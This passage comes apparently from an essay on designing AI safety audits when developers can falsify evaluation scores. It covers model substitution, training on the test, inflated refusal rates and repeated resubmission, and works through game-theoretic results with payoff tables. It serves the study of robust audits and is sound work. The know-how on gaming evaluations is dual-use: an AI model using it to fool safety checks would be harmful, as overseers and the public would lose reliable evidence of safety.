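A short proof sketch shows why no test beats this one. For any test, let *p* be the highest chance of approval it offers and *ŝ* the score that earns it. A developer at *s* can exaggerate to *ŝ*, which is worth *p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*s*). Whatever it chooses to do must be worth at least as much to it, so its chance of approval is at least *p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*s*). The auditor therefore approves a noncompliant system at least that often, and approves a compliant one with probability at most *p*. The test described above achieves both limits, so the auditor only has to find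 the best *p* and *ŝ*.

Two assumptions about cost hold this argument together. One is the upward triangular inequality, the condition met earlier that a single large lie costs no more than a chain of smaller ones. Between the point where chances begin and the operational standard, the chance of approval rises gradually, so a developer might prefer a small lie that improves its odds a little. Suppose it is at *s* and considers passing for *t*, somewhere below *ŝ*. That would be worth

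*p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*t*) − γ*c*(*t*|*s*) ≤ *p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*s*)

where the right-hand side is what honesty or a full lie is worth. The inequality is simply the assumption, multiplied by γ.

Costs that grow with the square of the lie violate the theorem's assumption. Suppose a lie of *d* points costs 0.2*d*², the standard is 2 and *p* = 1. The test then gives an honest developer at −0.2 a 3% chance of passing. By imitating a system just below 0, the developer could raise that chance to almost 20% at a cost of less than 0.01. So the theorem does not cover repeated attempts that rely on luck, whose cost rises at least this fast. Costs that rise ever faster with the lie can still satisfy the assumption, as in one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, where the cost has a proportional part and a squared part that both grow quickly as true safety rises.

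*Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft by the same researchers, finds the same three regions when the cost of falsifying is proportional to the size of the lie, and a different pattern when the cost is squared. In its example, true safety is uniformly distributed between −2 and 1. When the cost is low, some noncompliant developers exaggerate too under the best arrangement. Those with true safety between −1/3 and 0 exaggerate all the way to the top score, and the auditor approves them as often as compliant developers. Those between −1 and −1/3 exaggerate part of the way.

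The other assumption is that falsifying is "costlier to top". For a system exactly at the baseline, faking the highest score must cost at least as much as faking the lowest score worth faking. The proof needs this to rule out a test that gives a *bad* score the best chance of approval. Compliant developers would have to make their systems look worse to pass such a test, which might conceivably have advantages if looking worse cost a lot and looking better cost little. Under the assumption, the auditor can always replace the bad score with a good one that costs a baseline developer just as much to reach. The good score is farther from every noncompliant system, so the replacement keeps more of them out.

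The assumption matters in the numerical example, which gives only the cost of exaggerating upward. If lying downward cost the same per point, faking −3 from the baseline would cost 0.75γ while faking 2 would cost only 0.67γ, and the assumption would fail. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Supplement to Test Design under Falsification*, show that the theorem also holds without this assumption if developers can only falsify upward. Neither condition seems hard to meet for AI systems. A developer could easily make its model fail a refusal test.

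Other tests do equally well, but none of them eliminates falsification when costs satisfy the theorem's conditions. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that every optimal test induces essentially the same falsification as this one, or more if it makes developers worse off. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes the result as a standard so high that even a qualified party must make an effort to pass. Every compliant system below the operational standard does require that effort. At γ = 2, the half of compliant developers already above 1 can submit honestly and be sure of approval.

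### Who benefits when falsification becomes harder

The table gives the results of the best test at different costs of falsification. The developer's payoff is an average over all possible levels of safety, after subtracting what it spends on falsification.

| γ | Operational standard | Compliant systems approved | Noncompliant share of approvals | Auditor's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
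| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 6.5% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 6.5% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 100% | 6.5% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 3.8% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

As the cost of falsification, γ, rises, the auditor's payoff never falls, but the developer's rises, falls and then rises again. While γ is below 1.25, a higher cost lets the auditor raise the highest chance of approval without attracting more liars, which benefits the developer. Between 1.25 and 1.5, that chance is already 100%, so the auditor uses any further increase in cost to reduce noncompliant developers' chances of approval, while the same lie costs compliant developers more. Above 1.5, the auditor can lower the operational standard, so fewer compliant developers need to exaggerate, and those who do exaggerate less.

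Among values of γ above 1, developers therefore do worst at 1.5, the lowest value at which the auditor gets everything it wants. Almost every compliant developer then exaggerates to the top of the scale. On average, they spend 0.27 per submission to obtain approvals worth 0.40, so they lose about two-thirds of what they would have had if the auditor could see how safe their systems were.

γ measures cost relative to the value of release, so the more valuable an AI system is to release, the lower its γ at a given cost. Below γ = 1.25, the auditor's payoff shrinks in proportion to γ. At γ = 0.01, if falsification stays hidden, even a test with the best pass mark and probabilities approves only 0.8% of compliant systems and gives the auditor a payoff of 0.003.

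### If the auditor has the cost wrong

Any figure for γ is a guess. Suppose the auditor believes it is 2, sets the pass mark at 1 and trusts the result. If γ is really 1.8, developers as low as −0.25 pass and the auditor gets 0.39, barely less than if γ were 2. If γ is 1.5, developers as low as −1 pass and the auditor gets 0.3, the same as it would get with the naive mark if γ were 2. If γ is 1.3, developers as low as −2.33 pass. More than half of the approvals are then noncompliant, and the auditor loses 0.14 per submission, so it would have done better to reject everyone.

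Mistakes in the other direction do less harm in this example. If γ is really 3, the auditor wrongly rejects compliant developers below 0.5, because reaching the mark isn't worthwhile for them, but it still gets 0.375.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a harsher result for rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a cutoff. For any two different costs in a broad family, they construct a population on which a rule that is perfect under one cost can do no better than chance under the other. They chose the population to exploit the error about cost, as if most noncompliant systems in the example above were at −0.2, where a 10% mistake about γ lets them all pass. An auditor can't rule out such clustering if developers tend to stop improving a system just short of the standard.

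As a remedy, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose listing every cost that seems plausible and choosing the rule whose worst result across the list is best. They intend this for decisions where one bad round is unacceptable and there's no chance to learn from earlier ones. In the example, if γ could be anything from 1.5 to 3, a mark of 1.25 guarantees the auditor 0.34, compared with 0.3 for a mark of 1 and 0.175 for a mark of 2.

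The problem remains when the auditor knows the range of costs but not which developer has which. Suppose half of the developers have a γ of 1.5 and the other half 3. If the auditor could tell them apart, it would set marks of 2 and 0.5 respectively and get 0.4 from both. The best single mark is again 1.25, which approves developers with the lower γ down to −0.75 and rejects compliant developers with the higher γ below 0.75. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows more generally that some errors are unavoidable when groups differ in their costs and one published rule applies to all of them. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a model of hiring, combines this difficulty with costs that rise ever faster as the falsification grows, so it departs from Theorem 1 on both counts.

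How the cost of falsification grows with the amount falsified matters as much as its size. Raising the standard works because a noncompliant developer has to inflate its score by more than a compliant one, at a higher cost. If the cost is mostly fixed, which is plausible for model substitution and for training on the test, the difference is small. In the earlier example of such a cost, falsification costs 0.3 plus 1/60 for every point added to the refusal rate. With an operational standard of 100%, the cost of reaching it is 0.47 for a developer at the baseline of 90% and 0.57 for a developer at 84%. If a perfect score guarantees approval, the auditor has to approve the developer at 84% at least 43% of the time, whatever else it does.

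### If one approval could be catastrophic

When the stakes are high, Theorem 1 does not require the auditor to give a system it knows to be dangerous a 13% chance of approval just to keep the developer honest. The auditor's payoff can count harm in any unit, so we can assume that each point below the standard does 100 times as much harm as a point above it does good. At γ = 1, the best test then approves compliant systems 69% of the time. Noncompliant systems have a chance of approval only if they are within 0.2 of the standard, and that chance is at most 2%.

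If no benefit could justify a single noncompliant approval, the auditor would reduce *p* to 67%. That equals what a developer at the baseline spends to reach the top, so any developer below it would spend more than the chance of approval is worth. The auditor then doesn't need to know how many unsafe systems there are or how unsafe they might be. It rejects a random third of the compliant systems and all of the noncompliant ones.

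This guarantee holds only if the auditor knows the cost of falsification. If γ is 0.9 instead of 1, developers down to −0.86 can profitably fake a top score, and the auditor approves them 67% of the time. A 10% error is enough to cause many dangerous approvals where there were none, because the cost rises so slowly for large lies that a small overall reduction makes faking a top score profitable for many more developers. An auditor worried about catastrophe therefore has to lower *p* further, based on the lowest cost it can imagine, and if that cost is near zero it must reject nearly everything.

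The model also assumes that the test reads a submission exactly, but AI evaluations are far less precise. With 400 requests and a true refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the result could easily be off by more than the distance between −1 and 0 in the example. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point would take about 90,000 requests. Without that precision, the auditor can't set one chance of passing for a developer at −1 and a slightly higher one for a developer at −0.5. A high pass mark is less sensitive to noise, though some compliant developers will go to the trouble of exaggerating and still fail by chance.

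The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that the developer can change only how safe its system looks. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* allows the party under test to change its actual attributes at a cost. A developer at 0.5 that faces a pass mark of 1 could train its system to refuse more harmful requests everywhere. If that costs less than faking the extra half point, the higher mark makes the system safer, and a noncompliant developer might reach the baseline in the same way. How often this would happen depends on what safety work costs compared with falsification, which is as uncertain as γ.

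## Whether an audit should tolerate some falsification

The best test under hidden falsification relies on compliant developers to inflate their scores. A test that leads developers to submit honestly may not perform as well, because the revelation principle can fail when lying has a cost. The auditor may therefore have to choose between more accurate decisions and honest submissions.

### How an honest test loses a deterrent

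Perez-Richet and Skreta demonstrate the failure with an example that has three levels of true safety. Half the systems are at −3 (low), a quarter at 1 (middle) and a quarter at 3 (high), and the baseline standard is 0. Exaggerating by *d* points lowers the developer's payoff by *d*/5, and approval raises it by 1.

Suppose the auditor passes only systems that score 3. A low developer would have to exaggerate by six points at a cost of 1.2, so it submits honestly and fails. A middle developer has to exaggerate by only two points at a cost of 0.4, so it falsifies and passes. The auditor approves every compliant system and no others, and gets 1 per submission, which is the most it could get even if it saw the truth.

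Under the revelation principle, an honest test is built by giving each developer the same outcome for telling the truth that it gets under the original test. Middle developers end up approved under the original test, so the new test passes a score of 1 as well as a score of 3, and they no longer need to lie. But a low developer can now pass by exaggerating its score by four points, which costs only 0.8, so every low developer does. If the auditor keeps approving developers that pass, it loses 0.5 per submission.

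Under the old test, a low developer that posed as a middle one would have needed another 0.4 of falsification to pass. Under the new test, it passes without that extra falsification. This doesn't affect Myerson's proof, because lying is no burden in his setting, so removing the need to lie never removes a deterrent.

The best honest test for these three levels always approves high systems, approves middle ones 80% of the time and never approves low ones. The developer of a low system would lose 0.8 by falsifying to get an 80% chance of approval, so it gains nothing by lying. The auditor's payoff falls from 1 to 0.95. Developers of middle systems get 0.8, up from the 0.6 they had left after falsifying.

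With only two levels of safety, developers have no middle level to imitate, and Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that a test that induces no falsification can do as well as any other. In the first section's equilibrium example, 40 systems were compliant, 60 were not, and falsifying cost 0.4. The auditor approved 40% of the passes and gained nothing, because two-thirds of the noncompliant developers falsified. Suppose instead that the test fails 60% of high scores at random and the auditor approves every pass. Falsifying still gains a noncompliant developer nothing, so the developer may as well be honest. The auditor then approves 16 compliant systems and no others.

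In 1989, Lacker and Weinberg studied contracts for sharing the risk of an uncertain income, and showed by example that a contract that induces falsification can do better than the best contract that prevents it. The best contract that prevents falsification has fixed terms up to some level of income, and above that level the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. They did not work out the best contract that induces falsification.

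### Who pays for the inflated scores

In the uniform example from the previous section, compliant developers below the operational standard *ŝ* exaggerate up to it. Averaged over all submissions, they spend

(1/5) ∫₀^*ŝ* γ*x*/(1 + *x*) d*x* = γ(*ŝ* − ln(1 + *ŝ*))/5

The formula gives 2 × 0.307/5 = 0.12 at γ = 2, where the standard is 1, and 1.5 × 0.901/5 = 0.27 at γ = 1.5, where the standard is 2. These are 31% and 68% of the 0.4 that developers would get on average if the auditor could see true safety.

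Only some developers pay to falsify. Noncompliant developers pay nothing because they submit honestly. At γ = 2, compliant developers above 1 also pay nothing, while those between 0 and 1 spend an average of 61% of the value of release. If release is worth $50 million, they spend an average of about $31 million each to make a safe model look safer, and a developer exactly at the baseline spends the full $50 million.

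A compliant developer that refuses to inflate its score may be rejected. If all compliant developers were honest, a plain pass mark would reject half of them at γ = 2 and practically all of them at γ = 1.5. The version of the test with graded probabilities approves honest developers in this range 39% of the time on average at γ = 2, and 32% at γ = 1.5. Their expected payoff matches that of developers who lie, because they avoid the cost of lying, but most of them can't release their product while their less scrupulous competitors can.

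Falsification also harms people outside the audit. At γ = 1.5, nearly every approved system shows the top score, so a customer comparing two approved models can rarely tell from their scores which is safer. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) collects evidence of wider damage from other fields. After a scandal over manipulated waiting lists for liver transplants in Germany, organ donation fell by 20% to 40%. Families who gamed the priority rules for school places got better places at the expense of others. The paper also cites studies finding that dishonesty spreads. None of this evidence comes from AI audits, but a safety certificate would also lose its value if the public stopped trusting it.

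### A test that gives no reason to lie

The 2026 paper works out the best rule that leaves nobody a reason to falsify. It concerns things that authorities hand out without charging for them, such as public housing and green labels, on the basis of a score that applicants can falsify. Approval in a safety audit fits this description. If α(*s*) is the chance of approval at score *s*, and *c* now includes γ, the rule must satisfy

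α(*t*) − α(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*) for every pair of scores *s* and *t*

so the chance of approval can't rise between two scores by more than it costs to fake the difference. A sharp pass mark breaks this rule, because a developer just below the mark can reach it for almost nothing.

The best rule depends on how the cost of falsifying grows. If each extra point costs less to fake than the last, as with emissions software that a carmaker has already built, the chance of approval should follow an S-shaped curve that rises fastest around the baseline. In the uniform example at γ = 1.5, the chance of approval is 0 up to −1, 12.5% at −0.5, 50% at the baseline, 87.5% at 0.5 and 100% from 1 upwards. A developer at −1 could guarantee approval by faking a 1, but doing so would cost exactly as much as approval is worth.

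The table compares this rule with the best test that tolerates falsification.

| γ | Auditor's payoff, tolerant | Auditor's payoff, falsification-proof | Developer's payoff, tolerant | Developer's payoff, falsification-proof | Noncompliant share of approvals, falsification-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 12.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 4.8% |
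| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.4% |

Under the falsification-proof rule, at γ = 1.5, the auditor gives up 4.4% of its payoff and developers gain 209%, the same figures Perez-Richet and Skreta report. The case for the rule is strongest at this value of γ. At γ = 1, the auditor loses 8.5% and developers gain 98%. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, for costs of this kind, no developer does worse under the rule, whatever its true safety.

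The auditor loses so little because the falsification-proof rule makes its mistakes close to the baseline, where they matter least. A safety auditor might still object to the rule, because at γ = 1.5, 8% of the systems it approves are noncompliant, whereas the tolerant test approves no noncompliant systems. If the auditor refuses to approve any noncompliant systems, the chance of approval must be zero at the baseline and can rise from there only as fast as the cost of faking. The auditor then approves 68% of compliant systems and its payoff is 0.33, so preventing falsification lowers its payoff by 18% instead of 4.4%.

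An auditor that cares about the harm from falsification itself may still prefer a rule that prevents it. At γ = 1.5, the falsification-proof rule is certain to be better than every alternative if the auditor thinks a developer spending the whole value of a release on falsification is at least as bad as approving a system two points below the standard. This condition is demanding, and it is sufficient but not necessary. If the choice is only between the two tests in the table, the falsification-proof test is better once the auditor thinks such spending is as bad as approving a system 0.07 points below the standard.

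If each extra point costs more to fake than the last, as when memorising increasingly hard test questions, developers are most tempted by small lies. When the cost depends only on the size of the lie, the chance of approval rises with the score in a straight line from its lowest value to its highest, with a slope equal to the cost per point of a tiny exaggeration. If the cost grows with the square of the lie, that cost per point is close to zero, so the line is flat and the auditor must approve everyone or nobody.

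Repeated attempts that rely on luck have costs roughly like this, so to remove every temptation to resubmit, an auditor would have to ignore the score entirely. Tolerating some falsification works much better here. In the squared-cost example from *Score-based mechanisms*, where true safety lies between −2 and 1, the auditor can approve all compliant systems and no others, as long as faking one point costs at least as much as approval is worth. It sets the pass mark at the highest score that a developer at the baseline can fake without the cost exceeding the value of approval.

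### Fixed and unknown costs

The fixed part of the cost makes honesty easier to achieve. Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Online Appendix* (2026) shows that if any lie costs at least *k*, the chance of approval can jump by *k* at the baseline. Substituting a model probably has such a fixed cost. If falsifying costs 0.3 plus 1/60 per point, as in an earlier example, and systems are spread as in the uniform example, the chance of approval jumps from 3% to 33% at the baseline. The auditor then gets 0.138, compared with 0.142 under the best tolerant test. Developers get 0.147 instead of 0.027, because nearly all compliant developers incur the fixed cost under the tolerant test.

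When falsification costs differ between developers and the auditor can't tell who has which, a falsification-proof rule must deter the developer whose cost is lowest relative to the value of its release. In the uniform example, suppose that half of the developers have a γ of 1.5 and half have 3. A rule designed for 1.5 deters both groups from falsifying and gives the auditor a payoff of 0.38, compared with 0.34 under the best single pass mark. But if one developer could falsify at almost no cost, the rule would have to be almost flat for everyone.

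The rule also gives little protection if the auditor overestimates the lowest cost. If the auditor designs it for a γ of 2 but the true value is 1.8, a developer at −0.5 can fake a score of 0.5 at a cost of 0.9 and is certain to be approved. An auditor unsure of γ should therefore design the rule for a low value.

Preventing falsification can also take time. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer that can keep testing a worker on probation. A bad worker can work to pass for a good one, and to deter this, the employer has to limit how much it learns at any moment. If it can't commit to a future plan, it either makes the right decision after a costly delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake.

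### Adding claims that cost nothing

*Score-based mechanisms* considers applicants who make a claim at no cost and then submit evidence that is costly to falsify. An auditor could likewise hear a developer's claim before telling it what score to submit. The submission then counts as an action that the auditor requests, so the revelation principle applies again, in the broader form that Myerson proved in 1982. Developers make truthful claims, but the auditor may then ask them to submit a falsified score.

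In the paper's example, a college wants to admit all applicants with high scores, plus low scorers who like football. An applicant gains 1 from admission and loses 1 by faking a high score. The college asks about football and admits the low-scoring fans, but requires each of them to submit a faked high score with probability 75%. Other low scorers submit their real score and have a 25% chance of admission. Both groups of low scorers have an expected payoff of 0.25, so neither gains by lying about football.

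The draft presents this as the best arrangement for a college that dislikes falsification. But admitting everyone with a high score does slightly better, given the loss from falsification that the draft states. The example therefore explains how the mechanism works but does not show that it is worth using.

In a safety audit, a developer might make the free claim that it will release its model only to vetted laboratories, and the auditor might then accept a lower refusal rate. But the paper also proves that free claims are useless if the auditor insists on honest scores. Two developers with the same true score would both make whichever claim gave them the better chance of passing, so the auditor might as well decide on the score alone.

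### When the law requires truthful reports

If developers have a legal duty to report truthfully against the safety standard, a tolerant test works only when compliant developers break the law. A mechanism that requests falsified scores would be even stranger, because the auditor would be telling developers to break the law.

The law might also change who falsifies. Suppose compliant developers obey it and the others falsify whenever they benefit. At γ = 2, a pass mark of 1 rejects every compliant system below 1, and the auditor's payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.30. At γ = 1.5, the auditor gets essentially nothing from a pass mark of 2 and 0.19 from the graded version. It still gets 0.38 from the falsification-proof rule, which doesn't depend on anyone falsifying.

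Enforcement would be awkward under a tolerant test too. Investigators who found an inflated score would often have caught a compliant developer doing what the test required, and they would have to punish the developer or openly excuse it. But expected fines count towards γ in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, so once γ is above 1.5 in the uniform example, stricter enforcement would mean that fewer compliant developers need to lie.

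The falsification-proof rule has a legal problem of its own, because it sometimes approves a system whose developer has truthfully reported that it falls short. If the law forbids that, the auditor must use the stricter version, which approves only 68% of compliant systems at γ = 1.5. The auditor would also have to explain to a developer at 0.5, whose system meets the standard, why it had only a 50% chance of approval. A limited release might be easier to defend than a lottery. If both the benefit to the developer and the risk to the public grow in proportion to the number of users, approving release to half the intended users has the same effect in the model as a 50% chance of full approval.

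## The best test when falsification can be observed

When an auditor cannot observe falsification, only the cost of falsifying deters developers, and if that cost is zero, the auditor can learn nothing from any test. An auditor that can observe falsification can also deter it by trusting a developer's results less the more the developer falsifies. With the right test, this loss of trust can keep developers honest even when falsifying costs them nothing.

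### What the auditor observes

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the auditor observes the developer's falsification plan, meaning how often the developer disguises systems at each level of true safety. When a system passes, the auditor still doesn't know whether that system was disguised. An auditor would learn more if it wrote fresh requests and found that the model refused 84% of them. It would then have measured true safety and could ignore the official score.

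Suppose one developer will submit 100 systems, of which 30 are compliant and 70 are not. Approving a compliant system is worth 2 to the auditor, and approving a noncompliant one costs it 2. Each approval is worth 1 to the developer, and falsification is free. A former employee tells the auditor that the developer disguises three in seven of its noncompliant systems as compliant. The auditor now knows that 30 disguised systems are among the 100, but not which ones they are. (The published model has a single system, so these shares are probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

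In a 2018 draft, Perez-Richet and Skreta list several ways an auditor might learn the developer's falsification plan, including whistleblowers, boasting and visible spending on falsification. The auditor could also infer the plan from the test results. If 45 systems pass a test that only 30 should pass, the developer must have disguised 15. This inference requires many submissions and a reliable figure for how many actually comply, but an auditor that sees two or three models a year from each developer has neither.

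The developer fixes its plan before it knows which systems are compliant. This timing made no difference when falsification was hidden, but it does when the auditor can observe falsification, because disguising a noncompliant system then also reduces the auditor's trust in the compliant ones. The developer therefore has to weigh the gain on some systems against the loss on others. If the 100 systems came from 100 different developers and the auditor saw only the overall rate of falsification, the developers would not weigh the two, because each would get the full benefit of its own falsification while the others bore almost all of the lost trust.

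### Why pass or fail is not enough

Devaluation is the drop in a test result's value as evidence once the auditor sees that the developer falsified the test's inputs. Suppose a pass-fail test correctly judges whatever is submitted. If the developer disguises no noncompliant systems, 30 systems pass and each pass is worth 2 to the auditor. If it disguises 10, 40 systems pass, three-quarters of them compliant, and a pass is worth 1 on average. If it disguises 30, 60 systems pass, half of them compliant, and a pass is worth nothing on average.

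When the auditor can observe falsification, each additional disguised system lowers the value of every pass, whereas an auditor that can't see the extra falsification can't respond to it.

But a lower value does not hurt the developer as long as the auditor still approves. The developer therefore disguises exactly 30 systems and gets 60 approvals instead of 30. At that point the auditor has nothing to gain or lose by approving, and Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that it then approves. If the developer disguised one more system, the auditor would reject everything. The auditor's payoff is 0, as if it had no test, and the outcome is the one the developer would have picked if it had designed the test itself.

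Changing the accuracy of the test doesn't help. If the test mistakenly passes a tenth of noncompliant systems, the developer disguises about 26 systems instead of 30, and 30 noncompliant systems still pass. If the test fails half of the compliant systems, the developer disguises 30 and half of those pass, so 15 compliant and 15 noncompliant systems pass. The 2018 draft proves that no test with two results benefits the auditor when falsification is free.

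### Adding a middle result

The auditor needs a test result that it would approve if the developer is honest but reject if the developer falsifies at all. It can create one by giving the same middle result to some compliant and some noncompliant systems, in proportions that make systems with that result barely worth approving. The table shows the results if the developer is honest.

| | Top | Middle | Fail |
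|---|---|---|---|
| 30 compliant systems | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 noncompliant systems | 0 | 10 | 60 |

A compliant system gets the middle result with probability 1/3, and a noncompliant one gets it with probability 1/7. Half of the middle results come from compliant systems, so the auditor is just willing to approve systems that get it. It approves 40 of the 100 systems, 30 compliant and 10 noncompliant, and its payoff per submission is (30 × 2 − 10 × 2)/100 = 0.40.

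If the developer disguises one noncompliant system, that system's chance of a middle result rises from 1/7 to 1/3. Slightly fewer than half of the middle results then come from compliant systems, so the auditor rejects every system with a middle result. The developer loses about 20 approvals and gains a two-thirds chance of one more top result.

Once middle results no longer lead to approval, the developer might as well disguise more systems. If it disguises *k* systems, 30 + *k* look compliant and two-thirds of them get the top result. At *k* = 30, the developer is back to 40 approvals, but only half of the top results come from compliant systems. If it disguised any more, top results would no longer lead to approval either. So falsifying never gets the developer more approvals than honesty does.

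To derive the probability of 1/3, let *m* be the chance that a compliant system gets the middle result. For that result to be worth exactly 0, a noncompliant system must get it with probability 3*m*/7. An honest developer gets 30 + 30*m* approvals, and one that falsifies gets at most 60(1 − *m*). The auditor's payoff is 0.6(1 − *m*), so it wants the smallest *m* that keeps falsification unprofitable. That is *m* = 1/3, where the two numbers of approvals are equal.

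The auditor approves systems with either of two results, but it has to keep the results separate so that it can react differently to them when it sees falsification. If it merged them into a single pass, the developer would disguise about 23 systems, 30 noncompliant systems would pass, and the auditor's payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0. The recommendation principle, which reduced every test to "approve" and "reject" under hidden falsification, therefore fails here.

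An auditor could also run this as two pass-fail tests and randomly assign each system to one of them after the developer has prepared its submission. Two-thirds of systems take a strict test that only compliant systems pass. The rest take a lenient test, which every compliant system passes and noncompliant systems pass with probability 3/7. A pass on the lenient test counts as the middle result, and the auditor stops accepting these passes once it sees any falsification.

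The auditor doesn't have to promise to do this. After falsification, approving a middle result would cost it something on average, so it rejects out of self-interest. (A binding rule to reject any developer seen falsifying would get it the full 0.60, if it could be trusted to follow the rule.)

The design depends on knowing what share of systems are compliant. If the share is 29% instead of 30%, fewer than half of the middle results come from compliant systems even when the developer is honest, so the auditor rejects them all. The developer then loses no approvals by disguising systems, and the auditor's payoff drops from 0.40 to 0. As a precaution, the auditor could give noncompliant systems the middle result with probability 1/8 instead of 1/7. The middle result would then be worth approving as long as at least 27.3% of systems were compliant. But if 30% are compliant, the developer can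 disguise six systems before the middle result loses its approval, and the auditor gets 0.32.

### Many passing grades

A third possible result helps because the developer then has something to lose from the first system it disguises. But the developer loses nothing more between the first disguised system and the thirtieth. The auditor can add more passing grades so that disguising more systems in that range loses the developer more.

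Each grade can be labelled with the chance of compliance it would indicate if the developer were honest. A grade labelled 60% can lose some value before the auditor stops approving it, and a grade labelled 90% can lose more.

| Chance of compliance indicated by the grade | Most systems the developer can disguise before the grade loses approval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 14 of 70 |
| 75% | 23 of 70 |
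| 90% | 28 of 70 |
| 100% | 30 of 70 |

These limits don't depend on how often the test gives each grade, so the auditor can choose those frequencies freely and still know how many grades the developer will lose at each level of falsification.

Theorem 2 in Perez-Richet and Skreta gives the best test when there are two levels of safety and developers can only falsify upward. The test has one failing grade, which only noncompliant systems receive, and a continuum of passing grades from 50% to 100%. The grade frequencies make the developer indifferent between honesty and any amount of falsification up to the point where the auditor would reject everything.

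To write this condition down, let φ be the share of noncompliant systems that the developer disguises and *c* the cost of disguising one. *G*(φ) is the chance that a system that looks compliant gets a grade the auditor still approves, and *B*(φ) is the same chance for a system that looks noncompliant. Then, for every φ from 0 to 3/7,

(0.3 + 0.7φ)*G*(φ) + 0.7(1 − φ)*B*(φ) − 0.7φ*c* = 0.3 + 0.7*B*(0)

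The left-hand side is the developer's payoff from falsifying, and the right-hand side is its payoff from honesty. As φ rises, more systems look compliant, but *G* and *B* fall because fewer grades receive approval.

When *c* = 0, the solution gives the top grade to 62% of compliant systems and spreads the other 38% over the lower passing grades. It fails 90% of noncompliant systems and gives the other 10% a lower passing grade. The auditor gets 0.46 and the developer 0.37. If the developer disguises a third of its noncompliant systems, about 53 of every 100 systems look compliant, and 69% of those get a grade the auditor still approves. The developer therefore gets 37 approvals, the same number it would get by being honest. About 86% of the grades between the top grade and a fail indicate a 75% or lower chance of compliance, so they are among the first to lose approval.

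No test can do better, because the auditor could use any slack in the condition to fail more noncompliant systems. If a grade were missing, the developer would strictly lose by falsifying up to the level at which that grade would have lost its approval. The auditor could then use the grade to fail a few more noncompliant systems without making falsification worthwhile. Once the developer is indifferent at every level of falsification, failing more noncompliant systems makes some level profitable.

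No developer falsifies under this test. When there are only two levels of safety, a test that leads no one to falsify can do as well as any other, as is also true when falsification is hidden. The test also approves every compliant system, whereas the best test under hidden falsification has to reject some of them when falsifying is easy.

The next table compares the payoffs at different costs. The hidden column is for a test that passes compliant systems with probability *c* and fails all others. This is the best test when falsification is hidden and there are two levels of safety.

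| Cost of disguising a system | Auditor: hidden | Auditor: three results | Auditor: best observable | Developer: hidden | Developer: best observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The developer also gains from being observed. When the auditor can't see its plan, the developer can't show that it is being honest, and its compliant systems fare worse as a result. A developer that can choose should therefore want to let the auditor see its plan. It would still prefer the pass-fail test, which gives it 0.60 when falsification is free.

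Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test always gives the auditor at least half of what it would get if it could see true safety, even if falsification is free. The three-result test already guarantees this. If approving a compliant system gains the auditor *g* and approving a noncompliant one loses it *l*, the test achieves a share of

(*l* + *g*)/(*l* + 2*g*)

of the full-information value when falsification is free. This is two-thirds in the example. It approaches a half when the loss is small compared with the gain, and there are cases in which even the best test does hardly better than a half. According to their numerical analysis, the three-result test achieves at least 80% of what the best test does, and here it achieves 87%.

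By this formula, the three-result test does well when a wrong approval could be catastrophic. If a wrong approval does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the test achieves 99% of the full-information value. Even a very small amount of falsification then makes a top result not worth approving, so the developer has little to gain from falsifying. But the auditor must be able to notice that small amount. If 30% of systems are compliant, it is about 3 in every 700 noncompliant systems.

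Theorem 2 also assumes that developers only falsify upward. Otherwise, the developer in the example could make all 30 compliant systems look noncompliant and disguise 40 noncompliant systems as compliant. Half of the 60 systems that look noncompliant would then be compliant, so an auditor that had seen the plan would be willing to approve a system that fails. Under the three-result test, this plan would give the developer 51 approvals instead of 40. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the test remains the best if falsification in the two directions is costly enough. Making a safe model fail is easy, so most of the required cost might have to come from disguising unsafe models.

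### More than two levels of safety

When safety varies continuously, Perez-Richet and Skreta don't find the best test, and their guarantee of half the full-information value no longer applies. But their Proposition 9 describes a three-result test that does better than the best test for hidden falsification whenever falsification is so easy that the hidden-falsification test would have to reject some compliant systems.

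In the uniform example used earlier, true safety lies between −3 and 2 and the baseline is 0. If falsification is free, the test works as follows:

- A score of 2 gets the top result with probability 2/3 and the middle result with probability 1/3.
- A score from 0 up to 2 gets the middle result with probability 1/3 and otherwise fails.
- A score from −2 up to 0 gets the middle result slightly less often than that and otherwise fails.
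- A score below −2 always fails.

A developer whose system scores 1 fails two times out of three if it reports honestly, but inflating the score to 2 guarantees approval. The developer therefore plans to inflate the score of every compliant system to 2 and leave the others alone. The auditor sees this and approves anyway, because the middle result is still worth 0. Of 100 systems, the auditor approves all 40 compliant ones and about 13 of the 40 that score between −2 and 0.

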